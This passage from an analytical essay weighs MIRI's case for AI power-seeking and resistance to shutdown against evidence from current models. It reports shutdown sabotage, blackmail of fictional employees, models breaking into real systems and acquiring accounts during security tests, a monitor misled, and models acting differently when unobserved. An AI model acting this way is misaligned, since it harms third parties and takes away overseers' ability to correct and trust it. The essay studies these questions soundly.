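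Stuart Armstrong, a co-author then at Oxford, had devised a method called utility indifference that keeps the two sides in balance. In the version Soares and colleagues study, an agent that sees a press gets its shutdown utility plus a correction, which depends on the action it took first:

correction = E(normal utility | no press) − E(shutdown utility | press)

The agent now expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that it shuts down on command and that it won't give up even a little utility to change the odds of a press.

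Unfortunately, until someone presses the button, the agent also behaves exactly like one that is certain nobody ever will. For example, if it is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't spend any time making the machines stop when someone presses the button, because it plans as if that will never happen.

The same flaw gives the agent a reason to press the button itself. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button hasn't been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever it was disappointed, so that people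 would press the button.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might fix the coin problem, but that the machinery problem was central to the method. They pointed out that "shut down" is hard to define for an AI halfway through constructing a building. Their failure with one family of formulas doesn't show that no formula exists, and they expected the eventual solution to look nothing like theirs. Still, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post about the online resources for MIRI's 2025 book, connects the difficulty of corrigibility with MIRI's high confidence that alignment is hard.

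### Later work on shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved a more general result. It applies to any agent whose preferences are consistent in some fairly ordinary ways and which doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tampered with its button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that, as a consequence, patience and other traits that make an agent useful can strengthen its incentive to interfere.

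Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which sometimes picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. An agent can likewise prefer to stay on, yet prefer to obey once someone asks it to stop. An urgent request is also evidence that something terrible will happen if the agent continues. But how much this helps depends on what the agent wants. Soares and colleagues had imagined an AI built to maximize people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expected to steer it by telling it when they were unhappy. It would willingly learn from them whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist when they tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

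One proposal that builds on Thornley's work is to train agents that have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. They compare two courses of events only if both last equally long. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid games to come close to this, and the agents still collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game. Thorstad objects to the cost. If such an agent can extend its game by pressing a button, it chooses at random whether to do so, however many more coins the longer game offers. (Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson take the opposite approach. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defend building an AI that wants to be shut down, and argue that the danger of it manipulating people into doing so is less serious than the 2015 paper suggests.)

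*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes closest to the formula MIRI was looking for. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, first proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a broad class of situations. He then gives the agent five separate objectives: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He weights them so that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. In a one-round game, the agent's best policy provably meets every requirement that applies to a single round. For games with many rounds, Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of failure. The limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned its objectives.

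Nayebi's work suggests that the formula MIRI failed to find may exist, but its guarantees are narrower than they sound. The agent defers by waiting for approval before it acts, every time it can. The conditions for the many-round proof can hold only if the agent values each round less than half as much as the one before, which excludes the patient planners that worry MIRI most. Somebody must also get the five objectives into the AI accurately. Nayebi regards this as an ordinary machine-learning problem, while Yudkowsky argues in points 16 and 17 that nobody knows how to do it.

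### Why patches may not hold

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why Yudkowsky doubts that developers could fix an AI by forbidding each bad behavior they see. If an AI's preferred plan is X and the programmers add a penalty for X, its new preferred plan may be whatever is most like X without triggering the penalty. Suppose an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalize that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the list of banned substances, and it starts looking for a new one. The AI's goal hasn't changed, so each penalty only redirects its search. Similarly, when a new tax law closes one loophole, people move to the next.

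The argument applies only if the AI chooses actions for their consequences, it has too many options for anyone to list, and its programmers can't say exactly what they value. In tic-tac-toe, which has few options, a rule against playing in the center works because you can check that no other square serves the same purpose.

Penalties for deception have the same weakness. Soares and colleagues argue that an AI with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways to influence their beliefs that didn't fit its definition of deception. Even if it found none, they think it is a mistake to build an AI that runs this search and then add a penalty to counteract it.

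In the comments on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that designing an AI to "maximize X, minus some listed exceptions" is doomed, so he doubted that anyone sensible would do it. He expected advanced AI to work some other way. Yudkowsky replied that the designs Christiano favored would probably turn out to maximize something over a huge range of options once someone filled in the details. They therefore disagreed about whether advanced AI will be consequentialist at all, and much of point 23 depends on that question.

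### A great many strange preferences

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, presents the argument to general readers and replaces the paperclip maximizer with an AI whose goals are messier. In the book's online supplement, they imagine a superintelligence with anywhere from a hundred to ten million odd preferences, and they suppose that keeping people alive, happy and free isn't the best way to satisfy any of them. Such an AI would harm people through indifference, because it has other uses for what they need.

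Some of the preferences are open-ended, so the AI can never fully satisfy them. This makes the exception for modest goals, which Yudkowsky had allowed on Arbital, much harder to rely on, because a single open-ended preference is enough to give the AI a use for more resources. Suppose, for illustration, that each preference independently has a 1% chance of being open-ended. With a hundred preferences, the chance that at least one is open-ended is about 63%, and with a thousand it is nearly 100%.

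The same arithmetic makes it more likely that at least one of the preferences concerns people, but that might not help us much. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cared about the humans' region still changed it to suit its own preferences. A preference about people would help us only if it were for something we also want and outweighed whatever else the AI could do with the same resources.

From this starting point, Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the AI would have most of the aims on Bostrom's list, such as survival and acquiring resources, and would want to rely as little as possible on others' decisions. It would also want to prevent rivals. If people can build one superintelligence, they can build another, and the first might then have to share the universe's resources or might not survive. The AI can't control when a rival will appear, so it might act sooner than it otherwise would.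 Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about a group of superintelligences that had agreed to share, since its members wouldn't want to divide the resources further with newcomers.

They say these aims are useful for almost any goal, and they stress the "almost". They think a superintelligence that cares deeply about people is possible, but their prediction is about what will happen if developers race ahead with methods that can't reliably produce one.

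### Who would rob a bank?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad raises an objection that the last step of the argument must overcome. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it until humanity permanently lost control of its future. Many writers defend only the first claim, but the forecast depends on the third.

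He pursues money, in that he hopes to be paid every month, but that is far from being willing to rob a bank, which his scruples would stop him from doing even if he could get away with it. Very few people try to take over the world, and he thinks this is partly because most of us find the idea unappealing, whatever our chances of success.

MIRI's premises allow an answer. Apart from the risk of getting caught, Thorstad's only reasons not to rob a bank come from wanting things besides money. Someone without those other wants, who could always use more money and was sure to get away with it, would rob one bank and then the next. The superintelligence in the book is like this, with open-ended preferences, no concern for people and enough ability to win. If such an agent finds power useful, it has little reason not to take all of it.

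The argument therefore depends mostly on point 16, that training an AI on an objective doesn't make it want that objective, and in particular won't reliably make it care about people. Points 21 and 22 are reasons to think that greater capability won't solve this, and point 23 is a reason to think that people couldn't correct the problem afterward. Instrumental convergence matters less to the argument than its fame suggests, because an AI with Thorstad's scruples would find power just as useful but still wouldn't seize it.

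Yudkowsky's argument for point 16 also establishes less than MIRI's forecast requires. The evolution example makes it plausible that training will miss its target, but the forecast requires training to miss so badly that the AI gives human lives almost no weight against its other wants. Thorstad says his dog doesn't always do what he wants, but it won't eat him. Yudkowsky warns in point 23 that many of the reasons for resisting correction may occur to an AI only at high levels of intelligence, in which case good behavior from a weaker system would give little reassurance about a smarter one.

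## What current AI systems show about the argument

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks theorists like Yudkowsky pay too little attention to how real systems behave. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes the argument for inevitable power-seeking as he understands it. In this account, developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and gaining power helps with most of them. The model therefore develops either a tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning about every task that leads to power. It then treats the real world as another task and seeks power there too.

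Amodei calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. He thinks its most important hidden assumption is that an AI has a single, coherent, narrow goal and does everything purely as a means to that goal. Real models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, from which they inherit a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas". Amodei says later training seems to select among these personas more than it installs a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

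A programming model might correctly predict that seizing every data center on Earth would slightly raise its chance of finishing a program, and still just write the program because training shaped it to do that. Such a model is at most partly a consequentialist agent, and instrumental convergence is a poor guide to its behavior.

Amodei rejects the idea that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but he accepts a weaker claim that training is unpredictable and produces many strange behaviors. Some of these will be persistent and destructive, and in a capable enough model they could threaten everyone. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, or decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might also simply have a power-hungry personality and want power for its own sake, which Yudkowsky says is not what his own argument claims.

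### MIRI's reply

MIRI replied directly to the essay in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. MIRI calls the single narrow goal a common misconception and quotes Yudkowsky, who says that theorists talk about an AI with one want only because it is easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred wants would give the same results. His example is a utility function that gives 2 points for each expected paperclip, 3 for each staple, 1,000 for each giant mechanical clock, and so on.

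Suppose a paperclip takes a gram of steel, a staple takes a thirtieth of a gram and a clock takes a metric ton. A gram of steel is then worth 2 points as a paperclip, 90 as staples and 0.001 as part of a clock, so the agent turns all its steel into staples. If each extra staple is worth a little less than the one before, the agent will eventually make some of the other things too, but it will still leave no steel for people.

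This addresses the objection that an AI wouldn't have a single goal, as did the book's example of an AI with many strange preferences. It doesn't address Amodei's point that the motives are humanlike. Yudkowsky responds to that point by asking whether the AI would want a future full of happy beings who care about one another. He puts the chance of this at about zero, whether the AI has one uncontrolled want or a thousand, just as a hundred monkeys at typewriters are, for practical purposes, no more likely than one to produce Shakespeare. He compares training on human text to giving the monkeys statistics about which letters follow which in English, which would make them vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare, though he says they still wouldn't.

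The monkey comparison assumes that training captures little of human motivation. Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree about how much it captures, so the comparison can't settle their dispute. Letter statistics fail to produce Shakespeare because they capture so little of English, whereas a language model captures enough of it to recite *Hamlet*. Reciting a speech about kindness is still not the same as being kind.

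Mowshowitz responds to Amodei's other point, about teaching a model how to act, by arguing that an AI guided by virtues or rules would also usually find it good to become more powerful. He also thinks the psychological complexity of current models is a way of coping with their limitations, and expects it to disappear as those limitations do. Because this is a forecast about future models, Amodei's observations of present ones can't refute it.

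Part of the disagreement is over the word "inevitable". Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, objects to it in Shapira's interview *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, where he speaks only for himself. If he thought doom was inevitable, he says, "I would just be relaxing." His view is still not very close to Amodei's. He puts the risk from building a superintelligence with current techniques at probably over 90%, and the overall risk at 60% to 90%, because people might decide not to build it.

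### Models that avoid being switched off

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotage their own shutdown. Its researchers gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to comply. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged it less often.

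Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a rival explanation. The company's interpretability team built a similar test, in which the model had to collect problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. At the third request, the model learned that the next request would shut it down, so obeying meant abandoning the work. The team ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

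| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance warning, and shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% overstates the problem because the team counted anything except immediately making the next request as a failure, including attempts to hand in answers early or save them. With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs of each version. No failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Palisade's own clearer instructions didn't remove the resistance completely, and the DeepMind team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than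 its own.

The team concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behavior better than a "survival drive" does. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it often treated the shutdown as a possible puzzle. In a third of the failures without advance warning, and 89% of those with the first warning, the reasoning raised the possibility that dealing with the shutdown was part of the challenge.

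Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on a survival drive. His coffee robot stays on because it has coffee to fetch. A model that avoids shutdown while it has math to finish, and accepts it afterward, is doing much the same thing. One commenter on the DeepMind post made roughly this point, arguing that the model can see that staying on would help but doesn't find this a good enough reason to override a clear instruction. One of the researchers replied that this convergence is narrow, tied to one task and one set of facts, and isn't evidence that training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves. The commenter answered that the worry had always been about this narrow kind, since a model that thinks harder will notice that the same reasoning applies to many more tasks.

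The commenter is right about what instrumental convergence means, and the experiment seems to show a small case of it. But a clear instruction was enough to outweigh the tendency. That is encouraging for efforts to correct AI systems, though Yudkowsky would say that an exception that holds in a math test can still fail in a very different setting.

Amodei mentions an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude that it was going to be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Models from other companies often did the same. Blackmail gives the model leverage over people, which looks more like power than disabling a script does. Critics object that such scenarios push a model toward bad behavior, and Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed.

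### Break-ins during security tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents that did harm outside the laboratory. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access, and it broke into real systems. There were seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

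In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and then got into a real security company's database. To publish, it needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It looked for money to pay for the phone number and, when that failed, found a free alternative.

This is a very clear example of acquiring resources as a means to another goal, but on a very small scale. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond solving the exercise, tried to hide what they had done, or coordinated with other AIs.

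Anthropic itself attributes the behavior to two other faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran it from several points in the incident, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Something about being deep in the task seems to have biased how the model interpreted the evidence.

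The other models were less alarming. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but in most reruns it kept going. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted by the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

The finding of no concealment needs a small qualification, because Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its talk of simulations also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. Anthropic doesn't suggest that the model was trying to fool the monitor.

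The incidents mostly show recklessness, with a little instrumental convergence. They don't show whether the models would resist correction, because nobody tried to stop them at the time. They are also awkward for Amodei, because Anthropic had trained these models in how to behave as well as in what to achieve, and Mythos 5 still put the task first. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time.

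### Does good behavior carry over to new situations?

Anthropic thinks that more alignment training may explain some of the improvement. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it on a wider range of exercises meant to teach good conduct. In one type, the model can't complete the task without breaking a rule and is rewarded only for admitting failure. Researchers then scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 new scenarios. The half-trained version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version with the extra exercises averaged 2.8.

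Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left early versions of these exercises out of the released model. It did so partly because it suspected the exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them more usable.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. The training only involved giving advice, while the test had the model face the dilemmas itself. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did stories of AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the model's score on that test but didn't improve its results in separate audits.

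Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that one kind of training generalized and another didn't.

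Both experiments bear on Yudkowsky's claims that nobody has a general way to put a chosen goal into an AI and that skills carry over to new situations better than good behavior does, but neither is evidence about power-seeking. Developers can sometimes produce good behavior far from the cases they trained on, which is a point in Amodei's favor. They can't yet do so reliably, which has always been Yudkowsky's complaint. The experiments also move a model to a new situation while leaving its abilities roughly the same, whereas Yudkowsky is talking about a model that becomes far more capable.

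### Low risk because of limited ability

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, looked at whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training had less to do with it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. (Theirs was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.)

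If a model couldn't take over, the fact that it hasn't is very weak evidence about whether it would seek power if it could. That inability is also reassuring only while it lasts. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

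### Can anything test the forecast before it is too late?

In point 13 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky warned that evidence from weaker systems would be hard to interpret, because many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence won't arise naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous. His example is an AI that deliberately changes its behavior to look more aligned than it is. He suggests that if you know nothing else, you might guess that this problem comes about halfway through the order in which problems appear, so about half of them would appear only after AIs had started deceiving their developers. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, but they would have to foresee the right ones and find solutions that still work when those problems arise naturally.

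Point 14 is about problems that may not appear until an AI is fully dangerous. An AI can't seriously consider overpowering its creators until it expects to succeed. Researchers can simulate that choice and train a weaker model to choose well, but Yudkowsky expects this to be a superficial fix that fails in a superintelligence. The basic thought is reasonable, since you learn little about whether someone would rob a bank from years when they had no chance of getting away with it.

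Current models already show hints of the problem in point 13. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of Anthropic's tests as tests. A model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it believed nobody was testing it. This supports Yudkowsky's distrust of good test results. But it also means an early form of the problem appeared while models were still too weak to take over, and researchers could study it.

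Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the document METR reviewed, relies partly on experience with earlier models to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. Point 13 is a warning against this inference. The *Risk Report* itself lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) goes too far in claiming that no evidence could count against the case made in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If an AI could plainly overpower humanity but went on accepting correction for years, that would be excellent evidence against their forecast. This test would be decisive, but nobody should want to run it, because if the forecast is right, nobody would survive to record the result. The danger of testing the forecast does not prove that Yudkowsky is wrong.

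It does limit what Yudkowsky can claim from current models, though. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that MIRI is right, and you expect reckless behavior in current models with 80% probability if it is right and 60% if it is wrong. Seeing such behavior should raise your 50% to about 57%, but not seeing it should have lowered it to about 33%. Bad behavior from today's models can increase your confidence only if good behavior would have reduced it. Anyone who uses points 13 and 14 to dismiss encouraging results therefore can't count the break-ins as evidence that MIRI is right.

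Some of the premises are easier to test than the forecast. If skills carry over to new situations better than good behavior does, and this shows up gradually, then models should tend to behave worse in unfamiliar situations as they become more capable. Anthropic's scores for biased reasoning don't show that pattern. Most of its older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, Mythos 5 went back up to about 4, and Mythos 5.1 came down to 1.6. These scores are mild evidence against a gradual version of the claim, though they cover only one fault, measured by one company in simulations that a model might recognize as such. They are almost no evidence about a version in which the change comes suddenly, when an AI first becomes able to win. Experiments on weaker models can't provide much support for that version, so Yudkowsky's confidence in it has to come from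 his arguments about training and goals.
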